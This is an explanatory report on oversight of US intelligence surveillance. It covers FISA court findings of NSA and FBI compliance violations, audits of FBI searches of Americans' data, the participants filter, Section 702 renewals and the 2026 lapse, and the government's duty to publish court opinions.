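The court's 2006 order allowed the NSA to collect phone records in bulk but restricted how it could search them. An analyst could search for a number only if there was a reasonable, articulable suspicion that it was linked to one of the terrorist groups named in the order. The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers, which it automatically compared with each day's new records.

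Justice Department lawyers learned how the list worked at an NSA briefing in January 2009 and told the court six days later. The list then contained 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or about 11 percent, had met the required standard. The NSA had used the list in this way since the court first approved the program more than two and a half years earlier, and the government had described the list inaccurately in its reports to the court.

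The NSA said its staff had thought the standard applied only to searches of stored records, not to the comparison with new ones. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this reading of the court's orders "strains credulity". In his order of 2 March 2009, he wrote that the NSA had "so frequently and systematically violated" the privacy rules that this part of the program had never worked effectively.

In its explanation to the court, the NSA also said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system that handled the phone records. If so, even officials who took their duty of candor seriously could not have given the court a reliable account of how the system worked.

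Walton let the collection continue but required the NSA to get the court's approval before searching for any number, except to deal with an immediate threat to life. The NSA reviewed the whole system and found further violations. In September the court again let the NSA decide for itself which numbers met the standard.

### Domestic messages and "abouts" collection

The next major violation concerned the NSA's "upstream" collection, which takes messages from the cables and switches that carry Internet traffic. The NSA collected messages to and from its targets, and also messages that merely mentioned a target's email address or a similar identifier, which became known as "abouts" collection. The equipment sometimes captured a bundle of messages traveling together, such as the contents of an inbox, even though only one of them concerned a target.

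The government told the court about these bundles in May 2011. The NSA had been collecting them since before the court approved the first Section 702 certification in 2008, so judges had approved the program several times without knowing about them. Judge John Bates extended his review and questioned the government about the scale of the problem. To answer, the NSA examined a random sample of about 50,000 of the 13.25 million items it had collected upstream in the first half of 2011.

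Bates estimated from the results that each year the NSA collected between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles containing at least one message sent entirely within the United States. It might also have been collecting up to 46,000 single domestic messages. These were a tiny share of the more than 250 million Internet communications it gathered each year under Section 702. But the law was supposed to keep domestic messages out of the program, and many of the people involved had no connection with a target.

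On 3 October 2011, Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. He also objected that this was the "third instance in less than three years" in which the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program. Walton's case was one of the earlier instances.

The government revised the rules, and Bates approved them on 30 November. The NSA had to separate the riskiest bundles from other data and delete upstream messages after two years instead of five. Analysts could not search upstream data for information about particular Americans. In 2012 the NSA also deleted the upstream data it had collected under the old rules. The sample had let Bates measure a problem that the government had not counted before, but he could request the sample only after the government told him about the bundles.

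### The searches disclosed in 2016

NSA analysts broke the new ban on searching upstream data for Americans. The agency's inspector general and compliance staff found violations when they reviewed searches from 2015 and 2016. Analysts used one tool to search for Americans abroad whom the NSA was monitoring under other parts of FISA. The agency estimated that about 85 percent of these searches over six months broke the rules.

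The government did not tell the court how widespread the problem was until 24 October 2016, two days before a hearing on that year's certifications. The violations could have been occurring since the ban began almost five years earlier. At the hearing, the court blamed the delay on an institutional "lack of candor" and called the matter a "very serious Fourth Amendment issue". Judge Rosemary Collyer recorded these criticisms in her opinion of 26 April 2017.

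The court twice postponed its decision on the new certifications while the NSA looked for the causes, which included human error and the design of its search tools. Surveillance continued under the old certifications in the meantime. In March 2017 the NSA decided to end "abouts" collection and agreed to delete most of the upstream data it already held. Collyer then approved the new certifications. According to the PCLOB staff, the NSA has not resumed the practice. Congress restricted it in 2018 and banned it in 2024.

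The court did not discover any of these violations itself. Justice Department lawyers found the first, the government volunteered the second, and NSA reviewers found the third. Once the court knew about them, though, it could press the government to fix them. In 2011 and 2017 the government needed the court to approve a new certification within months, so it had a strong reason to satisfy the judge. A critical audit would not have threatened the program in the same way.

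The record can also be read less favorably. Each time, the court let most of the surveillance continue while the government fixed the problems, and it punished no one for the inaccurate statements. The public could not apply pressure, because the 2009 and 2011 rulings stayed secret until the government declassified them in 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

### The drug-trafficking certification

In 2024 Congress expanded FISA's definition of foreign intelligence to include information about international trafficking in drugs such as opioids and cocaine. In December the government filed a certification for collecting this information. On 20 February 2025, after a hearing and arguments from two amici, the court approved the certification and the rules for choosing targets. It rejected the NSA's and CIA's procedures for searching, keeping and sharing the information collected.

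The dispute concerned the stricter standard that FISA's definition of foreign intelligence sets for information about Americans. Information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against a listed threat, but information about an American must be "necessary" to that ability. The NSA's and CIA's procedures did not state the stricter standard or explain how to apply it. The government argued that the procedures included it implicitly because they referred to FISA's definition, and that the agencies' staff knew the rule well.

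The court had accepted similar wording in the other certifications, where targets must have some connection to a foreign government, a terrorist group or another specified subject. The drug certification was much broader and let the government monitor any foreigner abroad who was likely to communicate about the drug trade, including minor participants with no link to a foreign power. The court considered it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages would not be foreign intelligence, and some would contain evidence of ordinary drug crimes by Americans.

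The agencies submitted new procedures in March that spell out the stricter standard and explain how to apply it. Staff must now document why it is necessary to keep or share information about an American. The court approved the changes on 9 April. It also ordered the government to supply quarterly figures and random samples of searches for Americans, including each search's written justification and results.

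The court was able to find this defect before the surveillance began because it was in the text of the procedures, which a judge and two outside lawyers could read. The alert list, the bundled messages and the forbidden searches arose from how NSA systems and staff behaved, which the text would not show. The random samples may help with such problems because the court will see some of the actual searches, not only the government's summary of them, although the samples will still come from computers run by the NSA and CIA.

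In 2022 the court also refused to let the government extend the program to a new kind of company. It ruled that the company did not fit FISA's definition of a communications provider, so the government could not compel it to help. The Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023. The government then persuaded Congress to widen the definition in 2024, and the Justice Department promised to use the change only for the type of service involved in the case. The new law overrode the court's refusal, but the government had to go to Congress to get it, which brought a secret legal question into public debate.

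### *United States v. Hasbajrami*

An ordinary federal court has reached a different conclusion from the FISA court about searches for Americans' messages. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) traces the case to September 2011, when the FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence.

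The government revealed only after the sentencing that some of its evidence came from earlier surveillance under Section 702. The trial judge let Hasbajrami withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, this time keeping his right to appeal.

In 2019 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government may collect an American's messages without a warrant when it is lawfully monitoring a foreigner abroad. But it treated a later search of the stored messages for a particular American as a separate event that must itself be reasonable. It compared this to searching a phone taken during a lawful arrest, for which police still need a warrant. The record did not show what searches the government had made, so the court sent the case back to the trial court.

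In a decision made public in early 2025, the trial court ruled that such searches normally require a warrant. The government argued that the searches fell under the exception for foreign intelligence. The court accepted that they served a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement, but it found no evidence that getting a warrant would have interfered with the investigation. The searches had taken place over many months. The court added that they would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

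The FISA court judges the program as a whole, including the limits on targeting, searching and sharing, and does not require each search for an American to meet a separate constitutional test. It relied on that reasoning again in March 2025 when it renewed the three older certifications.

The government's main practical objection to a warrant requirement is that officials often search for an American's name at the start of an inquiry, before they have probable cause. At his confirmation hearing for FBI director, Kash Patel said that seeking warrants in real time was incompatible with protecting Americans. The PCLOB staff add that searches collect no new messages and that some are meant to protect the person named, for example by showing whether foreign hackers have broken into that person's accounts. They also report that in 2023 such searches helped the FBI stop a possible attack on American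 infrastructure less than a month after it identified the suspect.

The trial court's ruling would probably allow a search without a warrant in such an emergency, because the exception still applies when delay would do harm. It addresses the concern about early inquiries less well, since an official following up a vague tip may have neither an emergency nor probable cause. Some critics of the ruling instead worry that the government will claim urgency so often that the warrant requirement would have little effect.

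One case is weak evidence that the presence of a defense lawyer explains the different result. The FISA court now hears from amici too, and the only other ordinary courts to have ruled on the issue decided that such a search does not need its own warrant. But unlike a typical amicus, Hasbajrami's lawyers had a client whose messages the government had searched. The trial court could therefore ask whether getting a warrant would have delayed this investigation, instead of whether a warrant requirement might cause delays in general.

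He gained little from the ruling, however, because the trial court did not exclude the evidence. It found that the agents had acted in good faith by following procedures the FISA court had approved in 2011. The case was before the Second Circuit again in March 2026. If the appeals court upholds the warrant requirement, the FISA court could still approve searches without warrants, but trial courts in the Second Circuit could exclude evidence from those searches.

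## Audits and counts of searches of Americans' data

The FISA court relies mainly on audits by the FBI and the Justice Department to learn whether FBI employees follow the rules for searching Section 702 data. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched the data in the year after April 2024.

The FBI receives only the part of the collection relevant to its open national security investigations. In 2024, that part covered about 3.7 percent of all targets, but many of the program's known violations come from FBI searches. Until 2024, the FBI was also the only agency that could search the data for evidence of ordinary crimes.

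### From written reason to audit

Congress wrote most of the current controls into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024, although the FBI had already adopted many of them. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, explains how the controls work.

When an FBI agent searches for an American's email address, the bureau's system leaves out Section 702 data unless the agent chooses to include it. The agent must mark the address as a U.S. person's and write down specific facts showing that the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The search must also be narrow enough not to bring up other material unnecessarily. The law forbids searches made only to find evidence of a crime, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet the government's duties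 in litigation.

An FBI lawyer must approve a search of Americans' data before an agent runs it, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The law also allows a supervisor to approve it, but as of late 2025 the FBI still required a lawyer's approval. The FBI's deputy director must personally approve searches for information about elected officials, candidates, political organizations and the news media. A lawyer must also approve every batch job, which runs many search terms at once.

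The system records the search term, the date, the agent's identity and the written reason. Each week the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing and the Justice Department's National Security Division collect the logs, and each office reviews every search marked as a U.S. person query. The 2024 law gave the Justice Department 180 days to audit each search. Department lawyers report violations to the FISA court and, twice a year, to Congress.

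Employees whom the FBI finds negligent lose access to the data until they complete more training, and repeated negligence brings heavier penalties. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

The FBI does not track which of the most sensitive requests it turns down, so nobody can calculate an approval rate or check whether deputy directors apply the same standard. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had turned down several. The inspector general recommended recording denials, but the FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

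The law also bars political appointees from these decisions. Dan Bongino, who had never been a career FBI employee, became deputy director in March 2025, but the FBI classified his post as a career appointment. He declined the inspector general's request for an interview.

### Who the FBI searched for

Audits found few problems in the program's first years. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of improper searches, many of them in batch jobs, where one bad decision could affect thousands of names. In October 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. Unlike the other agencies with access to the data, the FBI did not require a written reason for each search for an American, so auditors had little to check.

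The FBI began to require reasons for searches in 2019, but it let employees pick them from a menu. Its systems still included Section 702 data in searches by default because the designers feared that staff would otherwise miss a threat. Some employees did not know they were searching that data.

In 2020 and 2021 the Justice Department reported improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In May 2023 the government released a FISA court opinion that disclosed roughly 278,000 improper searches.

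In September 2021 the FISA court called the problems with the FBI's searches "substantial and persistent". It also doubted the Justice Department's report that in three months nobody at the FBI had searched for an American solely to find evidence of a crime. By the end of that year the FBI had stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, required a lawyer's approval for large batch searches and replaced a menu of reasons for searching with a space for employees to write their own.

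### The fall in the number of searches

The table shows the FBI's U.S. person queries. The figures through 2024 come from ODNI, as reproduced in the inspector general's report, and the 2025 figure comes from the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

| Year | U.S. person queries by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
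| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures through 2024 are estimates for years that run from December to November. They count each search term once, even if staff ran it several times. Most of the increase in 2021 came from batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. The 2021 total is therefore a poor measure of how often an ordinary agent looked up an American.

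Searches fell most after the default setting changed. The FISA court compared a three-month period before the change with one after it and saw no other apparent explanation for the "precipitous decline." Much of the drop was therefore probably in searches that employees had never meant to make in Section 702 data.

The later decline worries some officials, who told the inspector general that agents might be skipping searches that could reveal a threat. They blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from auditors and fear of punishment, which some employees called "FISA jail". None of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so. The FBI, the Justice Department's lawyers and the inspector general have not studied the causes, so it isn't clear how many useful searches the rules have discouraged.

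Searches for politicians, journalists, religious organizations and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the privacy board's staff. The inspector general reported 1,075 for the twelve months to April 2025, but that number includes repeated searches and covers a broader FBI category. The rise could reflect more investigations that involve politics or the press, or more careful labeling of searches.

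### Compliance rates

Of the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, about 9.4 percent failed the legal standard in 2021, 3.1 percent in 2022, and less than 1 percent in the year after the 2024 law.

The privacy board's staff reported that 98.5 percent of U.S. person queries between April and November 2024 followed the rules. The inspector general reported a compliance rate of 98.6 percent for the twelve months to 20 April 2025, a period in which the department's lawyers found 127 violations among 9,089 searches. The two rates do not independently confirm each other, because the periods overlap and both rates probably rest on the same department's reviews.

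Most of the violations were minor. Of the 127 searches, 68 failed the legal standard. In 37 of those the employee had mistyped the search term, and in 13 the search was too broad, usually because the employee forgot to apply a limit a lawyer had approved. Only 18 did not have enough facts to justify them. Most of the remaining violations were searches that would have met the standard but lacked a lawyer's prior approval.

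An overall rate can hide a much higher rate in a single division. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinion of March 2025 lists reviews of 17 FBI divisions, in which 0.9 percent of all searches did not meet the standard. In one division, 46 of 396 searches, or 11.6 percent, did not meet it.

In October 2025 the inspector general concluded that the FBI apparently "is no longer engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying of U.S. persons". The office would not say that the problems were over, because it had reviewed only one year under the new law. It also relied on the Justice Department's lawyers to judge individual searches, and those lawyers work from logs that the FBI supplies.

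The inspector general doubted whether the FBI could audit itself. The internal auditing office that checks these searches had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen positions vacant. In March 2025 the FBI told the office that it would become part of another division, and the office's head resigned the next month. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department keep reviewing every search for an American after its legal duty to do so ended in April 2026. The FBI said it would keep working with the department on those reviews.

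### The filter function

Justice Department lawyers do not have their own access to the FBI's main search system, but they sometimes watch employees use it during reviews and training sessions. Through these observations, they have periodically discovered features that break the rules. Around August 2024, they learned of the "participants filter".

An agent viewing a foreign target's messages could open a list of the target's contacts and see how often each one appeared. The agent could then select one person and read only that person's messages. If the person was American, the agent had in effect searched for an American. The system did not treat the selection as a search, so it did not require a reason or a lawyer's approval. It also kept no record of the selection for either set of auditors to review.

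The March 2025 opinion and the inspector general's report together give this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About August 2024 | Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter and notified the FISA court |
| 17 September 2024 | The court ordered the government to report whether using the filter amounted to a search |
| December 2024 | The department gave the court an interim update |
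| 7 February 2025 | The department reported that selecting a person was a search and that it had no data for checking past use |
| By 10 March 2025 | The FBI switched off the filter at the department's direction |
| Later in 2025 | The FBI changed the filter to record each search and show the usual prompts, and the department approved its return |

The filter therefore stayed available for roughly six months after the Justice Department learned of it. Neither document gives the date the FBI introduced the filter. ODNI (2025) published the court's opinion on 12 September 2025, about thirteen months after the discovery.

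The Justice Department's lawyers thought that most of the filtered searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the legal standard if the original search did. The filter only narrowed the results of a search the agent had already made. The privacy board's staff likewise thought the privacy risk was probably minimal because the filtered results overlapped with the original ones. An agent who had properly searched for a foreign target could already read all the messages in the results, including those to and from Americans.

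This argument shows that the filter revealed no new messages, but not that each use of it was justified. A foreign target may write to forty Americans, most of whom may have nothing to do with the reason for examining the target's messages. The rules require a separate reason before an agent singles out one of those Americans. The department's own lawyers concluded that filtered searches for Americans had probably broken the rules on prior approval, written reasons and record-keeping.

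The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that criticizes warrantless searches of Americans' data, replies that the published compliance rates cannot be taken at face value because the audits missed filtered searches. The objection is sound for the 98.5 percent figure, which covers months when the filter was in use. The 2024 total of 5,518 searches also omits filtered searches. Part of the rise in 2025 may have come from the FBI starting to count them rather than agents looking up more Americans.

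### What a complete audit can miss

Auditors can find a common violation with a fairly small random sample. If 2 percent of searches break the rules, auditors who check 100 at random and recognize any violation they see have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Checking 149 raises the chance to 95 percent.

Auditing every logged search eliminates sampling error, but it misses searches the system failed to log. Suppose employees make 10,000 logged searches, of which 2 percent break the rules, and 5,000 unlogged searches, of which 20 percent do. Auditors who checked the log perfectly would find 200 violations and report 98 percent compliance. The true rate would be 92 percent, because they would miss the other 1,000 violations. They would still report 98 percent if there were 50,000 unlogged searches.

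Wrong labels cause a similar problem, because the full audit covers only searches that employees mark as U.S. person queries. In 2021 the Justice Department found more than 60,000 wrongly labeled searches, and in over 90 percent of them the employee had failed to mark an American as a U.S. person. After the 2024 law, the department's lawyers checked about 11,000 searches marked as concerning foreigners and found that 66 (0.6 percent) concerned Americans. One employee who relied on outdated guidance had made 37 of them. The lawyers could find these errors because the searches had been logged, even with the wrong label.

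The auditors have sometimes been missing entire logs. FBI employees run a small number of searches in a second system, and the FBI's internal auditors did not receive that system's logs until March 2025. To find unlogged searches, auditors need to examine the software and check that every function that can bring up an American's messages leaves a record. This is harder for the Justice Department's lawyers, who cannot use the system without the FBI's help.

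### The secret opinion of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court issued another opinion on Section 702. It was still secret in late November, when EPIC, a privacy group, sued for its release. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) cites three people familiar with the process who said the court had approved the surveillance until March 2027. Other details come from press reports and members of Congress who have read the opinion.

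The judge objected to tools that analysts use to process messages, according to a *New York Times* report of 9 April quoted in The American Prospect (2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation, also citing the *Times*, writes that the ruling bars the FBI, CIA and NSA from using filters that narrow search results to particular people in contact with foreigners. The Washington Times (2026) also describes the judge's concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. These accounts agree but may not be independent, and the *New York Times* attributed the reported ban to one unnamed person.

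If the reports are right, the problem went well beyond one FBI system. The barred tools might include the FBI's repaired filter, which the Justice Department judged lawful in 2025.

In its March 2025 opinion, the court had already raised a related problem at the NSA. One of the agency's systems let analysts search Section 702 data for identifiers, such as account names, that the NSA was monitoring under Executive Order 12333, which governs surveillance outside FISA. The NSA did not confirm that these searches met the standard for Section 702. The government argued that its internal policies made the searches compliant in practice, but the court found this not fully supported and ordered the government to provide more information. It is not publicly known whether the 2026 opinion concerns the same system.

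Members of Congress have described the opinion in stronger but vaguer terms. In a 13 April letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote that the court had "found major compliance problems". In a 3 June letter, Wyden (2026) referred to "serious abuses" that affect Americans' rights and directed senators to a classified letter with the details. Another member of Congress, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, wrote after reading the opinion that it raised serious concerns about how the FBI carries out Section 702.

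Wyden opposes renewing Section 702 without new limits, so he has a reason to choose strong words. But he has read the opinion, and his veiled warning in 2011 about a secret interpretation of surveillance law proved accurate. He does not say in his letters whether the abuses involved the filters. The court's reported decision to let the surveillance continue suggests the judge thought the government could fix the problems without ending the program.

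## Expiry dates and compulsory publication

Members of Congress who have read a secret ruling can warn their colleagues about it, as Wyden did, but they cannot make the government discuss it in public. Congress has tried to force such discussions by giving surveillance powers expiry dates and requiring the government to publish the FISA court's most important opinions.

### How a sunset clause shifts the burden

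To change a permanent law, both chambers must pass a bill and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Presidents seldom want new limits on their own agencies, so even a majority in Congress that objects to a surveillance power may be unable to restrict it. Under a sunset clause, the power expires unless its supporters pass a bill to renew it. Either chamber, or 41 senators using the filibuster, can block that bill until the government supplies facts or accepts changes.

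Suppose 40 of 100 lawmakers want to keep a power unchanged, 35 want to add a warrant requirement, and 25 want to end the power. If the law is permanent, the first group gets its way without a vote because the president would veto the warrant requirement. If the law is about to expire, the 40 need at least 11 more votes, so they have a reason to compromise. But if the 35 fear a lapse more than they want warrants, they will vote for an unchanged renewal at the last minute.

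### The phone-records power

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI seek court orders for "any tangible things", including business records, in intelligence investigations. Congress gave it an expiry date and renewed it in 2006, 2010 and 2011. The 2006 renewal required the FBI to present facts showing that the records were relevant to an investigation. Two months later the FISA court accepted the government's argument that whole databases of Americans' call records were relevant, and allowed the NSA to collect them in bulk.

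Many lawmakers who voted for the later renewals did not know about the bulk collection. The Justice Department prepared a classified description for all members to read, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House.

By the next expiry date, 1 June 2015, Snowden's leak had made the program public, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had advised ending it. The American Civil Liberties Union could sue because the leaked order covered a phone company it used. On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program, because everyone's records could not all be "relevant". The government argued that Congress had approved its interpretation by renewing the law, but the judges said Congress could not have approved a program that many members knew nothing about. They did not order the collection to stop, because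 the law was about to expire and Congress was already debating it.

By then the House had spent two years on the USA FREEDOM Act, a bill to end bulk collection. It passed the bill on 13 May by 338 votes to 88. Senate leaders wanted to renew Section 215 unchanged and blocked the bill, but they could not pass even a short extension. The power lapsed on 1 June. The next day the Senate passed the House bill by 67 votes to 32, and President Obama signed it.

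Bulk collection resumed for a six-month transition and ended on 28 November 2015. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the FISA court's approval to obtain those linked to a specific number or similar identifier.

The 2011 deadline had not changed the program, because the public and many lawmakers did not know the program existed. Public knowledge alone was not enough either. In November 2014, well over a year after Snowden's leak but with no deadline close, a similar reform bill got 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed. Reform succeeded only in 2015, when the program's opponents had both the facts and a deadline, though the appeals court's ruling that year also helped them.

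In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had collected under the replacement program since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the program in early 2019, but that August the director of national intelligence asked Congress to make the power permanent.

Congress instead extended Section 215 by three months, to 15 March 2020. The House passed a longer renewal shortly before that date, but the Senate did not, and the power expired. In May the Senate passed its own version, but House leaders withdrew the bill after President Trump urged Republicans to reject it. The FBI could still use Section 215 for investigations begun before it expired, and some terrorism and espionage investigations last many years. For new investigations, the FBI went back to a narrower law from before 2001, which covers only a few kinds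 of business, such as hotels and car rental companies.

### The renewals of Section 702

The table summarizes the three long renewals of Section 702.

| Renewal | Limits added | Powers added or limits removed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | None | None | 31 December 2017 |
| January 2018 | Court-approved rules for searches; a record of each search for an American; a court order before the FBI read the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases; notice to Congress before the NSA resumed "abouts" collection | No major new power | 31 December 2023 |
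| April 2024 | Stricter approval and auditing of FBI searches; a ban on most searches made only to find evidence of crime; a ban on "abouts" collection; a 180-day limit for reviewing major court opinions for release | More kinds of company must help; drug trafficking added; broader searches to vet foreign travelers; the 2018 court-order rule dropped | 20 April 2026 |

In 2012 the Senate rejected Senator Jeff Merkley's proposal to press for the release of important FISA court opinions and Wyden's proposal to obtain an estimate of how many Americans' messages the program collected. Judge Bates's 2011 ruling that the NSA had violated the Constitution was still secret. The government had let Wyden reveal only that the court had found some collection unreasonable at least once.

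The 2018 renewal introduced a requirement that the FBI get a court order for some searches. In the following years the FBI never obtained one, although auditors found searches that had required it.

In 2024 a proposal to require warrants for searches of Americans' data failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. The proposal made exceptions for imminent threats to life, searches with the person's consent and known signs of cyberattacks, but the Biden administration still opposed it, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. Republican holdouts did get the renewal cut from five years to two. The government also used the renewal bill to widen its powers, so it gained from the deadline as well as its opponents.

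### The lapse of June 2026

President Trump wanted to renew Section 702 for 18 months without changes. That proposal and a five-year version both failed in the House, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and on 17 April Congress extended the power only to 30 April.

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans against, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). To win votes, House leaders had attached a ban on a central bank digital currency, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Congress approves short-term extension of divisive US surveillance program hours before expiration*. The plan failed in the Senate, and on 30 April Congress approved a six-week extension.

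That extension came with a disclosure deal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked the administration to publish the FISA court's March opinion within 15 days, but it did not.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had helped bring mortgage fraud investigations against people Trump saw as adversaries. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to support an extension until Trump withdrew the choice. An attempt to extend Section 702 to 2 July failed, and the power expired on 12 June. By then Trump had nominated Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, as permanent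 director.

Surveillance continued because a transition rule in the 2008 law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The court had approved the program in March for another year, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The government had also obtained a new approval shortly before the April 2024 expiry date.

After the November elections, the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the power. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described the plan to put it in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before the new Congress met. Baratta quotes him as saying "it's going to be a very different 702" if lawmakers wait until 2027.

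Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from the organization and 26 other groups opposing any renewal in a must-pass bill. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. By 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether the defense bill would include the renewal. It was still unresolved in the latest account, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December.

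### The duty to publish major opinions

The USA FREEDOM Act also required the director of national intelligence, in consultation with the attorney general, to review every FISA court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of each opinion as possible. The government can black out sensitive details or, if even that would be too dangerous, release a summary. Congress and the public can therefore learn things they would otherwise learn only from a leak, such as how the court understood the word "relevant".

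The government took 178 of the allowed 180 days to publish the court's opinion of 18 March 2025. The deadline for the opinion of 17 March 2026 was 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the administration missed it.

In July, before the deadline, senators asked Todd Blanche in writing whether he would declassify the opinion in time, and he answered "Yes." He was attorney general by October. Clayton said before his confirmation only that the government was "working arduously to expeditiously declassify" it. VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), a summary of reporting by *WIRED*, quotes both answers.

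In a letter reported on 26 October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law. They told Clayton and Blanche to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by 6 November. The White House, the Justice Department and Clayton's office did not answer *WIRED*'s questions. On 24 November EPIC sued Clayton's office under the Freedom of Information Act for failing to respond to its October request for the opinion.

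An appeal may be causing the delay. Senator Alex Padilla wrote that the Justice Department was challenging the parts of the ruling that limit its filtering tools, and the government might not want to publish an opinion that a higher court could soon overturn. It may also need time to remove details that would show foreign targets how the tools work. But neither reason explains why it has not released a heavily redacted version or a summary.

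Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The missed deadline is strong evidence that the administration disregarded its duty to publish, but weak evidence of its motive. Whatever the motive, the delay helps its case for renewing the surveillance law. According to VPNLab, the agencies' fact sheets from March 2026 cite a 98.9 percent compliance rate for FBI searches of Americans and omit the court's findings. Senator Dick Durbin, who has read the opinion, told colleagues in June that it would change their view of the surveillance law.

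Members of Congress can read the opinion in secret during the delay, but they cannot quote it to voters, and outside experts cannot check the government's account. The government faces no automatic penalty for missing the deadline, and surveillance continues whether or not it publishes. Congress could change that by making the next renewal take effect only after the government releases the opinion.

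### Dangerous gaps and weak deadlines

Supporters of Section 702 argue that regular expiry dates put lives at risk. In their November letter, the three officials warned of danger to people in the United States and to troops abroad. The government has said that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, a morning intelligence summary, relies on information collected under Section 702. That figure reflects how often analysts use the program, but without it they might still be able to get some of the same information from other sources.

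The gap would still be large if the March approval expired without a renewal. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government would generally have to seek individual court orders instead. Such orders covered about 600 targets in 2025, compared with about 350,000 under Section 702, and many Section 702 targets would not meet the probable-cause standard the orders require.

The danger was much smaller in the first months after the lapse. The transition rule preserves communications companies' duty to help and their protection from lawsuits, though some commentators worried that the companies would stop cooperating. The FISA court faced a similar question in 2008, after the temporary law that preceded Section 702 expired, and ruled that it could still make a company obey a directive issued before the expiry.

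A lapse can also remove protections for Americans. The repeal covered neighboring sections that required the government to get a court order before targeting an American abroad. Before 2008, it needed only the attorney general's approval.

Supporters also object that a deadline leads to bargaining over unrelated matters, as happened with the digital-currency ban and the dispute over Pulte. In June, Democrats probably influenced Trump's choice of intelligence director, but they got no new limits on searches. Critics reply that the deadline was not the obstacle, because Republican leaders let the power lapse rather than allow votes on reforms.

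Critics also complain that the transition rule let the government keep the Section 702 program running for nine months after Congress failed to renew it, so opponents gained little from the June deadline. They argue that attaching the renewal to the defense bill would weaken opponents' position further, because lawmakers who wanted to vote against Section 702 would have to vote against military funding too. Congress used that method in December 2023 to extend the power for four months.

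A president might also try to replace the expired power with an executive order. On 6 June, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies prepare for a lapse and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A broad order would revive the legal dispute over President Bush's warrantless program, because FISA still restricts electronic surveillance inside the United States. It would also weaken the sunset clause, since lawmakers have little to bargain with if the president can continue the surveillance without them.

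## Inspectors general, whistleblowers and leaks

An expiry date gives lawmakers leverage over an agency, but they still have to find out what the agency has done wrong, and much of what they learn comes from people inside it. Inspectors general are employed to investigate misconduct. Other employees can complain through a procedure set out in law or leak what they know to the press.

### What an inspector general can see and do

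The president nominates the CIA's inspector general, the Senate confirms the nominee, and only the president can remove the inspector general. The office has obligations to both the CIA's director and Congress, according to *Inspector General*, a page from the agency's archived website.

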